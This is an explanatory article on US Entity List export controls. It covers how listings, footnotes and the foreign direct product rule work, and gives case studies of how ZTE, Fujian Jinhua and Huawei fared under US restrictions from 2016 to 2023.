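# Export controls on named firms when supplies are short or suppliers can be replaced

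## What a listing forbids, and what it leaves open

The Entity List names foreign companies, research institutes, government bodies and individuals. Sending them goods or technology covered by US export rules requires a licence from the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, keeps the list as a supplement to the Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules on exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. The best-known entries are Chinese, including the telecoms maker Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC.

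A listing names a buyer and obstructs its purchases. The harm to the buyer depends on who else can sell it the same goods, and the seller's losses depend on whether other customers are waiting. Both conditions change with the market, so the same legal text can have large effects in one year and small ones in another.

### Who decides

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first published the Entity List in February 1997. According to its *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025), the aim was to warn exporters about buyers that might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. A later BIS rule (2008) widened the grounds for listing. Under BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*, officials now need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a firm has acted, or may well act, against US national security or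 foreign policy interests. Officials can list a firm that has broken no US rule, for example because the firm or its government kept US inspectors from checking where goods ended up.

Officials from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, in some cases, the Treasury decide which firms to list through the End-User Review Committee, which Commerce chairs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* sets out the procedure. Any of the agencies can propose a name, and the committee votes within 30 days, with a majority enough to add it. Removing or changing an entry takes a unanimous vote, so it is easier to list a firm than to remove it, because one agency can block a removal at the committee stage. An agency that loses a vote can appeal to two higher bodies and then to the President.

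A committee vote to list a firm has no effect until BIS publishes the firm's name. Reuters (2026) reported in June, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the committee had voted in 2025 to list the AI company DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other firms. It said the administration was holding the listings back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

The list held four firms in 1997. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) counts 3,313 firms from 88 countries today. Before 2018, BIS never added more than 25 Chinese firms in a year. Since then it has added about 140 a year on average, including 308 in 2024. The paper counts 1,097 Chinese firms when it sorts the list by country and 1,227 when it keeps every entry with an address in China. Such gaps are normal because one firm can have several entries. *Exports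 Restricted to 82 More Entities*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, records that BIS once had to change a single firm's listing in four places, under France, Iran, Senegal and the United Kingdom.

Koren and Spicher (2026), in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, calculate that BIS added names every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. After a trade truce between Washington and Beijing in October 2025, BIS stopped adding names for about a year. It resumed in November 2026 with seven firms, including the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed.

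### What needs a licence

A licence is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. A listing means that a licence is needed whenever the listed firm is a party to the deal, whether as purchaser, end user or just forwarding agent. This covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers between two parties in the same foreign country. The exceptions that let exporters supply many other customers without a licence almost never apply to listed firms.

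Each entry states which goods it covers and how officials will judge licence applications. Most entries cover everything under US jurisdiction, including ordinary commercial items, although some are narrower. Officials usually apply a presumption of denial, which means they refuse a licence unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to grant it. They judge applications for some goods case by case. How much trade a listing stops therefore depends on the licences BIS grants, and the list does not show those.

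A listing can take effect before it is formally published. BIS made the Megaspeed rule effective as soon as it put the text on public display, according to the Kazakh news agency Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Goods already on their way to a port usually get through. A firm also keeps whatever it bought before the listing, so one that expects to be listed has a reason to stock up.

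Goods made abroad are harder to control. US jurisdiction covers goods in the United States or of American origin, and foreign goods with more than a set share of controlled American content. Many of the products that a Chinese technology firm wants fall outside these categories. To control those products, BIS relies on the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with specified American technology, software or equipment.

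Suppose a Chinese firm designs a chip and orders it from a Taiwanese foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. The chip contains no American parts and never enters the United States, so an ordinary listing of the Chinese firm may not cover it. But the foundry uses an etching machine built with American technology. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, the machine counts as a "major component" of the plant if it is essential to production, and the chip counts as the plant's product. If the foundry knows the chip is for a firm whose entry carries the right mark, it needs a US licence to ship it, even though neither company is American.

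The mark is a footnote. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created Footnote 1 in August 2020 and Footnote 4 in October 2022, in the same rule that introduced controls on advanced AI chips. BakerHostetler's alert *Expanded Export Controls on Doing Business with China* lists the entries that first received Footnote 4. Footnote 4 is stricter than Footnote 1 because the American technology that triggers it also includes information-security software and know-how, and exporters cannot use the licence exceptions available for Footnote 1 firms. BIS's summary table, *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024), gives the covered output as any item, so the rule applies to a plain power-management chip as well as an AI processor. It also covers parts that a supplier builds into equipment the marked firm has ordered, so the firm cannot avoid the rule by having someone else assemble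 its servers.

Firms on the list without a footnote can still buy many goods abroad. When BIS left Footnote 4 off Megaspeed's entry, a former White House official argued that the listing would hardly affect the company's purchases of chips made in Taiwan, but BIS rejected that interpretation.

### What stays lawful

The Entity List restricts sales to a listed firm, but BIS states in its FAQ that a listing does not prohibit purchases from the firm. BIS has no authority over imports into the United States. It does warn buyers to be cautious when a listed firm offers them American goods, since the firm may have obtained them unlawfully.

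In August 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he had told Apple "plainly" that the administration did not want it to buy Chinese memory chips. Yet Stanciuc (2026), in *The US told Apple not to buy Chinese memory chips*, points out that Apple could lawfully buy standard parts from YMTC, which is on the Entity List, as well as from CXMT, which is not. Apple would need a licence to send them the product information required for customised parts, but memory requires little such information.

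Several other dealings also remain open:

- Banks may move money for a listed firm, so long as the payment does not finance an unlawful export.
- Universities and companies may do joint research with listed institutions if the results are for open publication.
- Suppliers may sell to a legally separate subsidiary of a listed firm, unless it acts as a front. The Affiliates Rule would end this for firms that listed parties own by half or more, but BIS has suspended it until 10 January 2027.

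Unlisted affiliates are a large gap in the controls. Koren and Spicher cite an estimate that the Affiliates Rule would add about 20,000 companies in China alone, compared with the 1,100 to 1,230 that the list names. Firms can also change their names. BIS listed Tenco Technology Company in 2019 for trying to obtain American electronics for Iranian weapons, and had to amend the entry in 2022 and 2024 as the company renamed itself.

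### How a listing differs from other restrictions

News reports often use "blacklist" for several instruments that do quite different things.

| Instrument | Whom or what it targets | Selling to the firm | Buying from the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | A named foreign firm or body | Needs a licence, which BIS usually refuses | Lawful |
| Item-based control | A product and a destination | Needs a licence for that product, whoever the buyer | Unaffected |
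| Denial order | A person who has lost US export privileges | Unlawful if it breaches the order | Unlawful if it breaches the order |
| Financial sanction (SDN List) | A person or firm whose assets the Treasury has blocked | Generally barred for Americans | Generally barred for Americans |
| 1260H list | An alleged Chinese military company | Unaffected | Barred for the Pentagon, open to commercial buyers |

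Item-based controls apply whatever name the buyer uses. The AI chip controls in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), for example, cover chips bound for China that exceed set technical limits. Such controls do not cover goods below the limits, while a listing normally covers cheap and old goods too. A listed firm that orders a controlled chip is subject to both.

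A denial order withdraws export privileges outright, whereas a listing still lets the exporter apply for a license. A financial sanction is by far the harshest of the five measures. The Treasury's Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) List blocks the target's assets and generally bars Americans from dealing with it at all (*Program and Events FAQ*, 2025), which stops purchases as well as sales. Customers of a metal producer or chipmaker on that list can therefore lose their supply overnight, whereas the law does not require them to stop buying from a firm on the Entity List.

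The Pentagon's 1260H list restricts the Pentagon's own procurement and does not control exports. The Pentagon cannot sign new contracts with listed firms from 30 June 2026, and a wider ban on buying their goods and services begins a year later, according to the Takshashila Institution's *An Updated 1260H List*. A phone maker can legally ignore the list, though it may face political pressure if it does.

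### Buyers, sellers and two kinds of shortage

A listed firm loses suppliers but keeps the legal right to sell to its customers. The damage depends on whether it can find another supplier at home or in a third country, or buy through a middleman. The listing affects customers only indirectly. They may lose supply later if the firm cannot get machines or spare parts, or they may leave because they fear further restrictions. Customers who cannot easily do without the firm's products have a reason to oppose the listing, and their governments may take their side.

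A listing can cause a shortage. If a chipmaker loses access to replacement parts, its output drops and the carmakers that rely on it run short. A listing can also take effect in a market that is already short for unrelated reasons, as with the memory shortage that had Apple looking at Chinese suppliers. An existing shortage makes the listing's effects harder to judge. A listed firm's output may fall because the whole industry is waiting for parts, and if its sales rise, high prices may be hiding real damage from the listing.

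To see how market conditions affect the seller, suppose a supplier can make 100 units a year and a firm bought 10 of them each year before it was listed.

Suppose a supplier can make 100 units and a listed firm wants 10. If other customers want 120 units, the supplier sells those 10 to someone else on the waiting list and loses nothing. If they want 95, it would have sold all 100 and now sells 95, so it loses 5 sales. If they want only 85, it would have sold 95 and now sells 85, so it loses 10 sales and has idle capacity. It then has a reason to lobby Washington, apply for licences, move production out of reach of the US rules, or avoid asking where a distributor's orders end up.

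The example assumes that every customer pays the same price for the same unit. If the listed firm pays $130 per unit and others pay $100, the supplier loses $300 by selling the firm's 10 units to others, even in a sold-out year. A supplier that has built a custom part for the listed firm may find no other buyer at any price. And if demand from other customers drops from 120 units to 85 the next year, the supplier loses 10 sales because of a listing that had cost it nothing before.

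In a slack market, a listed firm can turn to sellers outside the reach of US rules, which have units to spare. In a sold-out market those sellers have waiting lists too, so the firm has to outbid another customer. If it does, that customer can buy the 10 units that the American supplier has just freed. The two buyers have then swapped suppliers, and the listed firm has paid a higher price but lost no goods. Suppliers therefore lose little by obeying a listing during a shortage, but the shortage deprives the firm of goods only if sellers outside the rules are few or cannot make what it needs.

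### Four yardsticks for "effective"

People who call a listing a success or a failure often have different results in mind. Four of them recur.

The narrowest test of a listing is how many of the restricted goods still reach the firm. *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (2024), a post by Crosignani and colleagues on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, traced the supply links of Chinese firms that BIS had restricted. American suppliers dropped these firms and became 50 to 75 percent more likely to end relations with customers in China generally. The restricted firms meanwhile took on new Chinese suppliers and bought more from foreign suppliers that the controls did not affect, so counting only American shipments would overstate what they lost. BIS may also have a more modest aim than stopping deliveries. It can list a doubtful firm in order to review shipments to it beforehand,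 and by that test a listing can work while goods continue to flow under licence.

A listing's effect can also be measured by the firm's output and size. Albertson and colleagues use revenue, employment and assets, and find that Chinese firms shrink after a listing but mostly stay solvent. This measure requires a comparison with similar unlisted firms, because a listed firm can grow in a boom and still be much smaller than it would have been without the listing.

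Delay to technology is what most defenders of the chip controls care about, and it is the hardest of the four to measure. It is how much later a listed firm can make, say, a given generation of chip than it could have without the listing, and nobody observes what would have happened without the listing. A listing can also speed the firm up, because losing foreign suppliers gives it a reason to develop its own substitutes. Several studies reviewed by Albertson and colleagues find more research spending and more patents after a listing. But patents are weak evidence of catching up, because a firm also files them when it has to reinvent what it used to buy.

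The last yardstick is cost to the listing country and its allies. Crosignani and colleagues found that shares in the affected American suppliers fell by about 2.5 percent, relative to what the market would predict, in the twenty days after an announcement, a total loss of about $130 billion. The suppliers' revenue, profits and employment also declined, and over three years they did not make up for this by building new customer relationships elsewhere. On average, they were closer to the supplier with 85 orders than to the one with 120. Allied firms can also lose sales, when a footnote obliges a foreign foundry to turn away an order. Some of the cost may come only years later, if the suppliers that grew up to serve a listed firm start to compete with American ones for other customers.

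## ZTE and Fujian Jinhua, 2018: firms with no replacement supplier

In 2018 the US government cut two Chinese firms off from American suppliers, and both soon stopped their main work. ZTE, which made telecoms equipment and phones and had sales of RMB 109 billion in 2017, stopped most operations 24 days after BIS issued a denial order against it. Fujian Jinhua was a start-up that planned to make DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones. BIS put it on the Entity List when its plant was almost finished, before it had reached volume production. ZTE had been on the Entity List in 2016, but that listing did it almost no harm.

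### ZTE's first listing, 2016 to 2017

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added ZTE, its affiliate ZTE Kangxun and two other entities to its Entity List on 8 March 2016 over a scheme to send US-controlled goods to Iran (*Additions to the Entity List*, 2016). ZTE's chief executive at the time, Shi Lirong, had signed a plan to route the goods through "detached" companies, which were shell companies with no visible tie to ZTE.

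Sixteen days later BIS suspended most of the effect by issuing a temporary general licence, a blanket permission that exporters could use without applying. This restored the rules that had applied to ZTE on 7 March. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* (2017) records four extensions, the last to 29 March 2017. BIS would renew the licence for a few months at a time, and only if ZTE was cooperating with the investigation.

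ZTE's business hardly changed in 2016. Its revenue rose from RMB 100.2 billion in 2015 to RMB 101.2 billion that year, according to ZTE's *2018 Annual Report Summary and Results Announcement*. It posted a net loss of RMB 2.4 billion, but made a profit of RMB 2.1 billion before one-off items. The largest one-off item was RMB 6.3 billion of non-operating expenses, about the size of the fines ZTE agreed to pay in March 2017.

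In that settlement ZTE admitted 380 violations and accepted penalties of $1.19 billion, a record for an export control case. BIS suspended $300 million of that and a seven-year denial of export privileges, on condition that ZTE commit no further violations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Removal of Certain Persons From the Entity List* (2017) took ZTE off the list on 29 March 2017 and put Shi Lirong on it.

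### The denial order of April 2018

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* (2018), ZTE had told the bureau in two letters that it had disciplined, or was about to discipline, 39 employees over the Iran scheme. BIS asked for proof in February 2018, and in March ZTE admitted that it had not sent the letters of reprimand it had described and had paid nearly all of those employees their full 2016 bonuses. ZTE argued that it would have been irrational to risk a ban that "would effectively destroy the Company" over a few letters and bonuses. BIS replied that ZTE had taken irrational risks before, including setting up a team in 2016 to destroy records of its Iranian business. On 15 April 2018 BIS activated the ban, to run until 13 March 2025.

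The ban went much further than the 2016 listing. ZTE could no longer apply for, obtain or use any licence. The ban covered "even common, off-the-shelf" components and commercial software, according to the law firm alert *Commerce Suspends Export Privileges of Chinese Telecom Giant ZTE* (2018). Nobody could install, maintain, repair, modify or test American equipment that ZTE owned. The ban also covered using, storing and selling goods that had already left the United States, including parts in ZTE's own warehouses.

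American firms supplied an estimated 25 to 30 percent of the components in ZTE's products, including Qualcomm processors and Corning glass for its phones, according to a legal note on JD Supra. ZTE could not ship phones without processors. Taiwan's MediaTek also made them, but switching takes months of redesign and testing because a phone's circuit board and software are built around one processor. ZTE's base stations also relied on programmable chips and high-speed signal converters that came mostly from a handful of American companies.

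ZTE asked the Commerce Department to suspend the ban on 6 May. Three days later ZTE's *Inside Information Announcement* (2018) told investors that its "major operating activities" had ceased, though it still had enough cash. Telecompaper's *ZTE suspends operations in face of US ban* cites reports from Asia that the company had begun suspending sales earlier that week. The quarterly figures, in billions of RMB, show how sudden the stop was:

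| 2018 | Revenue | Net profit | Net profit before one-off items | Operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 27.5 | −5.4 | −0.03 | −0.2 |
| April to June | 11.9 | −2.4 | −2.4 | −4.9 |
| July to September | 19.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −5.2 |
| October to December | 26.7 | 0.3 | −1.1 | 1.0 |

ZTE's revenue fell by 57 percent from the first quarter of 2018 to the second. The large first-quarter loss predates the ban and comes almost entirely from one-off items, because ZTE charged the later US penalty to that quarter. The second-quarter loss of RMB 2.4 billion is a better measure of what the interruption cost. ZTE lost RMB 7.0 billion over the whole year, which it blamed mainly on the $1 billion penalty and on operating losses and provisions caused by the ban. The penalty and the lost business did roughly comparable damage, so the full-year loss overstates the effect of losing suppliers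 alone.

The losses of ZTE's customers are harder to measure. ZTE earned more than a third of its 2018 revenue outside China, mostly from phone carriers that could not quickly replace the equipment in their networks. The Australian carrier Telstra stopped selling ZTE phones in May, and MTN, a large African operator, warned investors that it depended on ZTE equipment. ZTE's revenue was almost back to its first-quarter level by the end of the year, which suggests that most carriers waited for it to resume supply.

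### The settlement

On 13 May, four days after ZTE announced the halt, President Trump said he was working with China's president, Xi Jinping, to get the company back into business. On 8 June BIS approved a new settlement. ZTE had to pay $1 billion within 60 days and place another $400 million in escrow, which the US government could claim after any further violation. BIS also imposed a new ten-year denial order but suspended it for as long as ZTE complied. Fourteen directors resigned on 29 June, and a new president took over the following week.

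The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) lifted the ban on 13 July, after ZTE had met both payment terms. The ban had lasted 89 days and had been meant to last almost seven years. The Senate had voted in June to restore it, but negotiators from the two houses of Congress dropped the provision in July. By March 2019 ZTE (2019) was forecasting a profit of RMB 0.8 to 1.2 billion for the first quarter of that year.

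### Fujian Jinhua

The Fujian provincial government backed Jinhua (Brown and Lim 2018, *SinoTech*), which was building a $5.7 billion plant. Jinhua had no memory technology of its own and was developing its process with UMC, a Taiwanese foundry. Micron, the American memory maker, sued both companies in 2017, accusing them of taking its trade secrets. UMC sued Micron in Fuzhou, China, in January 2018 and won an interim ban on the sale of 26 types of Micron memory in China, according to eeNews Europe's *US ban set to thwart Chinese DRAM entry*.

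BIS listed Jinhua on 30 October 2018 for reasons that were as much commercial as military. The U.S. Department of Commerce argued in *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018) that Jinhua's new capacity, probably built on American technology, threatened the long-term survival of the US firms that supply memory for military systems. Two days later the Justice Department announced an indictment of Jinhua and UMC for economic espionage and the theft of Micron's trade secrets.

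The listing covered every item under US jurisdiction, with a presumption that license applications would be denied, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of an Entity to the Entity List* (2018). Jinhua had been buying from American equipment makers, probably including Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA-Tencor. The chip analyst Linley Gwennap said in Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. restricts exports to Chinese semiconductor firm Fujian Jinhua* that building a leading-edge plant without them was "pretty much impossible".

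The plant was nearly complete, so getting the machines it already had to work was more urgent than buying new ones. A memory plant puts each silicon wafer through hundreds of steps of coating, etching, cleaning and measuring. The equipment makers' engineers install the machines, adjust them until every wafer comes out the same, and return to replace parts that wear out, some within weeks. A plant needs this help most in its first year. An established chipmaker has staff who have run the same machines for years and can keep them going for a while without the manufacturer. Jinhua had few such people and no finished production process, so new machines would only have added capacity it could not yet use.

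BIS did not need a servicing clause like the one in ZTE's denial order, because American spare parts, software updates and technical instructions all need a licence. An engineer on site could do little without supplying one of these, so the equipment makers' safest course was to withdraw their staff. Press reports at the time described American engineers leaving the plant within days.

UMC suspended its development work for Jinhua at about the same time. UMC ran its own plants on the same American equipment and had American customers, so it risked losing far more than the Jinhua contract. Jinhua no longer had the engineers who understood its machines or the partner that was designing its process. Early in 2019 the press reported that Jinhua was about to stop production, which had not gone beyond trial runs.

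The criminal case took far longer. UMC pleaded guilty in October 2020 to a reduced charge of trade secret theft, paid a $60 million fine and agreed to help the prosecution. A federal judge in San Francisco tried Jinhua without a jury and acquitted it in February 2024 because the prosecutors had not proved their case. The listing had stopped Jinhua on suspicion more than five years earlier, and an acquittal does not take a firm off the Entity List.

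### Why they stopped so fast

The two cases support parts of a common explanation for the speed, which is that both firms had small stocks, depended on suppliers in a single country, and needed those suppliers' constant help.

The evidence on the effect of stocks is weak. ZTE's halt after 24 days looks like a company running out of parts, but the denial order covered American parts that ZTE already owned, so larger stocks might not have kept it running. ZTE also had good reason to be seen complying, because it was asking Washington for leniency. Stocks mattered little for Jinhua because it owned most of its machines and lacked expertise, such as visiting engineers' knowledge of how to fix new faults, which a firm cannot stockpile.

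Dependence on one country fits both cases better, as long as it means having no replacement for particular parts and services. Less than a third of ZTE's components were American, but losing them was enough to halt the company. Most listed firms can turn to other suppliers at home or abroad. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, cite the Dutch company ASML, which sold more chipmaking machines to the targeted Chinese firms until the Dutch government, under US pressure, restricted the exports years later. In 2018 China had few makers of advanced chipmaking tools or phone processors, and Jinhua's plant was already designed around American machines, so it could not have replaced the whole set with Japanese or Dutch ones.

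The need for continuing service explains Jinhua's case well but ZTE's less well, because a shortage of parts was enough to halt ZTE's production lines even if its machines were serviced.

When BIS first listed ZTE in 2016, the company depended on American parts much as it did in 2018 and had no better substitutes. Yet it carried on as normal for a year because BIS had licensed the trade. Dependence made ZTE vulnerable, but the company was harmed only when BIS stopped the goods.

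These are only two cases, and they are well known because both firms stopped so quickly. For Jinhua, the listing, the indictment and UMC's withdrawal also came within days of one another, so UMC might have left over the criminal charge alone.

### How long such a measure can last

The ban on ZTE worked faster than almost any other US trade restriction on a single company, and the government lifted it within three months. It may have been so effective that it provoked opposition. Halting ZTE put Chinese jobs at risk, left carriers on several continents without a supplier and deprived American component makers of a large customer. Beijing could raise all of this with the White House during trade talks. Jinhua had no customers to complain, and its suppliers lost little. KLA-Tencor's chief executive told investors that the listing would have no financial impact in 2018 or 2019. The listing was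 still in force when Jinhua's trial ended in 2024.

The ZTE case can also be read less pessimistically. BIS imposed the denial order to punish ZTE for lying, and punishments usually end when the offender meets the terms. ZTE paid a fine, replaced its board and accepted a ten-year threat of a new ban. If the aim was to make ZTE obey US export rules, the ban did not need to last seven years. A three-month ban would have done very little to hold back Chinese telecoms technology, had that been the aim. A government that wants lasting technological delay has to be willing to tolerate complaints for years, and in 2018 the Trump administration was not willing to do that in ZTE's case.

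The halt also showed other Chinese companies what a sudden cut-off could do. Huawei had built up a large stock of American parts by the time BIS listed it in May 2019.

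## Huawei, 2019 to 2023: stockpiles, a gap in the rule, and a delayed fall

Huawei makes telecoms networks and phones, and designs many of the chips inside them. In 2018 its revenue was more than eight times ZTE's. BIS put it on the Entity List in May 2019, but its sales kept growing for well over a year before falling by 29 percent in 2021. Between the listing and the fall in sales, Huawei drew on its stockpiles, and BIS extended its rules to chips that foreign foundries made for the company.

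### The listing and its exemptions

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) took effect on 16 May 2019. It covered Huawei and 68 affiliates outside the United States, with a presumption of denial for licences to supply them with any item under US jurisdiction. BIS cited a federal indictment of Huawei on charges of supplying American goods and banking services to Iran without a Treasury licence. It included the affiliates because it expected Huawei to buy through them if they were left off, and it added another 46 that August.

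Within days the Bureau of Industry and Security (2019) issued a temporary general licence, much narrower than the 2016 licence that had restored all of ZTE's trade. Huawei's licence let suppliers maintain networks and phones already in use on 16 May 2019 and share research on security flaws, but not supply parts for new models.

The licence mainly protected Huawei's customers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), it was meant to give users time to find other suppliers. Rural American phone carriers were the most exposed, and a trade group estimated that up to a quarter of them ran Huawei equipment. BIS asked for comments in March 2020, and all thirteen companies and trade associations that replied wanted the licence to continue. BIS let it lapse on 13 August 2020 and kept only the provision for security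 research.

Huawei's most visible loss in 2019 was access to Google's apps for its new phones. Phones it had already launched kept Google's app store, maps and email, but new models could not carry them. Chinese buyers hardly noticed, because Google's services do not operate in mainland China, but phones without them were difficult to sell in Europe.

### What Huawei could still buy

Most of the chips Huawei needed fell outside the 2019 listing, because they came from foreign plants and controlled American content made up no more than 25 percent of their value. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that made Huawei's best processors, concluded that it could keep supplying them. Some American companies found that they could also supply Huawei with goods made in plants abroad. The memory maker Micron resumed some of its shipments within about a month.

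Huawei said its purchases from American suppliers rose from $11 billion in 2018 to $18.7 billion in 2019. The 2019 total shows that the listing did little to stop deliveries in its first year. It is not evidence that trade carried on as usual, because some of the purchases were made before the listing and some were stockpiling.

Huawei's *Annual Report 2020* describes a tool for staying below the content limit. It calculated the American share of each order and could adapt to a change in the limit within 30 minutes. Other systems managed switches from one component or circuit board to another and warned early of parts that might run late.

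### Building the stock

Huawei's stock of raw materials, which includes chips not yet built into products, almost doubled during 2018 to about RMB 35 billion. The most likely reason is the ZTE ban that April. The stock rose to almost RMB 60 billion by the end of 2019. Total inventories rose over 2019 from about RMB 95 billion to RMB 165 billion, or from 13 to 19 percent of annual revenue.

The total was about the same at the end of 2020. Huawei had bought heavily before the September deadline described below, but had then begun to use up its most advanced chips. Operating cash flow fell from RMB 91.4 billion in 2019 to RMB 35.2 billion in 2020, while profit rose slightly. A buying rush would have this effect, though other payments may have contributed.

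These figures are a poor guide to how long Huawei could keep producing. A phone needs all its parts, so a stock of screens and cameras is of little use once the processors run out. A network base station sells for far more than a phone and needs far fewer chips per yuan of sales, so Huawei could supply that business for much longer from a stock of the same size.

### Closing the gap, May to September 2020

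BIS acted against the foreign-made chips on 15 May 2020, a year after the listing. Its amendment to the *Export Administration Regulations* (2020) created Footnote 1 and attached it to Huawei and its 114 listed affiliates. The amendment required US licences for two kinds of foreign goods, chip designs that Huawei had produced with specified American software or technology and chips that a foundry made to a Huawei design on equipment derived from American technology. Almost every advanced foundry uses such equipment.

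Chips already in production on 15 May could still ship until 14 September. That gave foundries about four months, roughly the time needed to make an advanced processor and have it packaged and tested. One company asked BIS to extend the deadline to mid-November, and BIS refused because no other producer had asked for more time.

The May rule depended on who designed the chip. Taiwan's MediaTek designed processors for sale to any phone maker, and these did not count as Huawei designs. MediaTek could therefore sell them to Huawei even if they came from the same TSMC production line as Huawei's own chips. Press reports that summer described large orders from Huawei to MediaTek. American firms selling similar chips needed licences, and BIS acknowledged that this put them at a disadvantage.

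BIS removed the design condition on 17 August. As the law firm Covington stressed in *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to US Technology Abroad* (2020), the rule now covered foreign-made chips regardless of who designed them. It also covered chips that other firms built into equipment for Huawei. BIS also added 38 more Huawei affiliates to the list, many of them in its cloud business.

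Two of the exceptions that BIS refused to grant industry bear on supplier substitution. A trade association wanted BIS to exempt older radio and signal-conversion chips, sold since 2011 or earlier, but BIS said it wanted to review every transaction. Another commenter asked BIS to promise licences for non-sensitive American goods that Huawei could clearly get elsewhere. BIS replied that it would treat American and foreign goods alike, which in practice meant extending the presumption of denial to the foreign ones. In 2019 the listing had moved some orders from American sellers to Asian ones, but the August rule blocked sales by both.

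TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei by 14 September, and the Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix stopped at about the same time. Huawei provided about 14 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2019. TSMC's revenue still grew by about a quarter in 2020 because other customers took the capacity, as in the example of the supplier with 120 orders for 100 units.

### The fall

Huawei's revenue fell by 11 percent in the last quarter of 2020, its first quarterly decline, according to Fortune (2021). An analyst quoted there in March 2021 expected its chip stocks to run out that quarter or the next. Fortune added that Huawei would probably struggle to buy chips even if the US lifted its restrictions immediately. By then there was a worldwide chip shortage, and Huawei would have had to wait behind other customers at every supplier.

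The annual figures, in billions of RMB, show the delay:

| Year | Revenue | Change | Consumer business | Net profit | Research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 721.2 | +19.5% | 348.9 | 59.3 | 101.5 |
| 2019 | 858.8 | +19.1% | 467.3 | 62.7 | 131.7 |
| 2020 | 891.4 | +3.8% | 482.9 | 64.6 | 141.9 |
| 2021 | 636.8 | −28.6% | 243.4 | 113.7 | 142.7 |
| 2022 | 642.3 | +0.9% | 214.5 | 35.6 | 161.5 |
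| 2023 | 704.2 | +9.6% | 251.5 | 87.0 | 164.7 |
| 2024 | 862.1 | +22.4% | 339.0 | 62.6 | 179.7 |

Huawei put its 2025 revenue at about RMB 880 billion, still slightly below 2020 before any allowance for inflation.

Huawei's revenue fell by RMB 255 billion in 2021, and the consumer business, which is mostly phones, accounted for RMB 240 billion of the drop. Sales to phone carriers fell by about 7 percent, and sales to other businesses rose slightly. The record profit that year is misleading because it includes a gain of more than RMB 50 billion, mainly from selling businesses.

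The largest of those was Honor, Huawei's cheaper phone brand, which was selling about 70 million phones a year. In November 2020 Huawei sold it to a group of dealers and a company backed by the Shenzhen city government. Because Honor was no longer part of a listed firm, it could buy processors from Qualcomm and use Google's services, and by early 2022 it was among the best-selling brands in China. Huawei could keep its remaining chips for its more expensive phones. The sale also made Huawei's revenue fall by more than it would have from the chip shortage alone. If Honor's phones brought in an average of RMB 1,200 each, they account for about RMB 84 billion, a third of the 2021 decline. But Huawei sold Honor because of the controls, so that loss is part of their effect.

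Huawei's share of the phone market fell more steeply than its revenue. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei’s Revenue Hits Record $122 Billion in 2019 Despite U.S. Ban* reports that Huawei shipped 240 million phones in 2019, 17 percent more than the year before. That was about 18 percent of the world market. In 2020 it held first place only in the second quarter, when the pandemic had hurt Samsung's markets more than China's, though Crosignani and colleagues call it the largest smartphone maker that year. Its share fell to about 8 percent by the last quarter of 2020 and, without Honor, to about 3 percent in 2021.

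### Licences for older technology

The one opening in the August 2020 rule was that BIS would consider licence applications case by case for foreign-made goods that could support only equipment below the 5G level, such as 4G phones. Qualcomm received a licence for 4G processors that November. According to records Congress released in 2021, BIS approved 113 licences worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers between November 2020 and April 2021. A licence sets a maximum for sales, and actual deliveries were probably far smaller.

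Under the licences, Huawei's P50 phone of 2021 had a fast Qualcomm processor but no 5G, although most new phones in China had it by then. The licences kept Huawei in the phone business with a weaker product and let American suppliers keep some sales. They also reduced the pressure on Huawei to find a Chinese processor quickly. In early 2023 BIS largely stopped granting new licences, and in May 2024 it revoked some that Intel and Qualcomm still held. By that point Huawei again had its own 5G processor.

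### What Huawei replaced, and how long it took

Replacing a supplier took anything from a few months to more than five years:

| What Huawei lost | Replacement | Time from the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Google's apps and app store on new phones | Its own app store and services | About 4 months, with far fewer foreign apps |
| Regular access to Google's version of Android | HarmonyOS, its own operating system | 25 months until it ran on phones, over 5 years until a version dropped Android apps |
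| Some American radio, Wi-Fi and audio parts | Its own designs and Japanese or European parts | About 6 months |
| 5G processors from TSMC | SMIC, using a 7-nanometre process | About 3 years |
| 5G radio parts made abroad | Mostly Chinese suppliers | About 3 years |
| American chip design software | Its own and Chinese tools, for 14-nanometre and older chips | Almost 4 years |

Huawei's early success in replacing American chips was less secure than it looked. Engineers who took apart one of its flagship phones in late 2019 found no American chips, because Huawei's chip arm, HiSilicon, had designed replacements for many of the radio parts. Other models in 2020 still contained American chips. But HiSilicon owns no plants and relied on outside foundries, so once the foreign direct product rule reached those foundries, Huawei lost many of the replacements too. Its new phones had no 5G for almost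 three years, until the Mate 60 appeared in August 2023.

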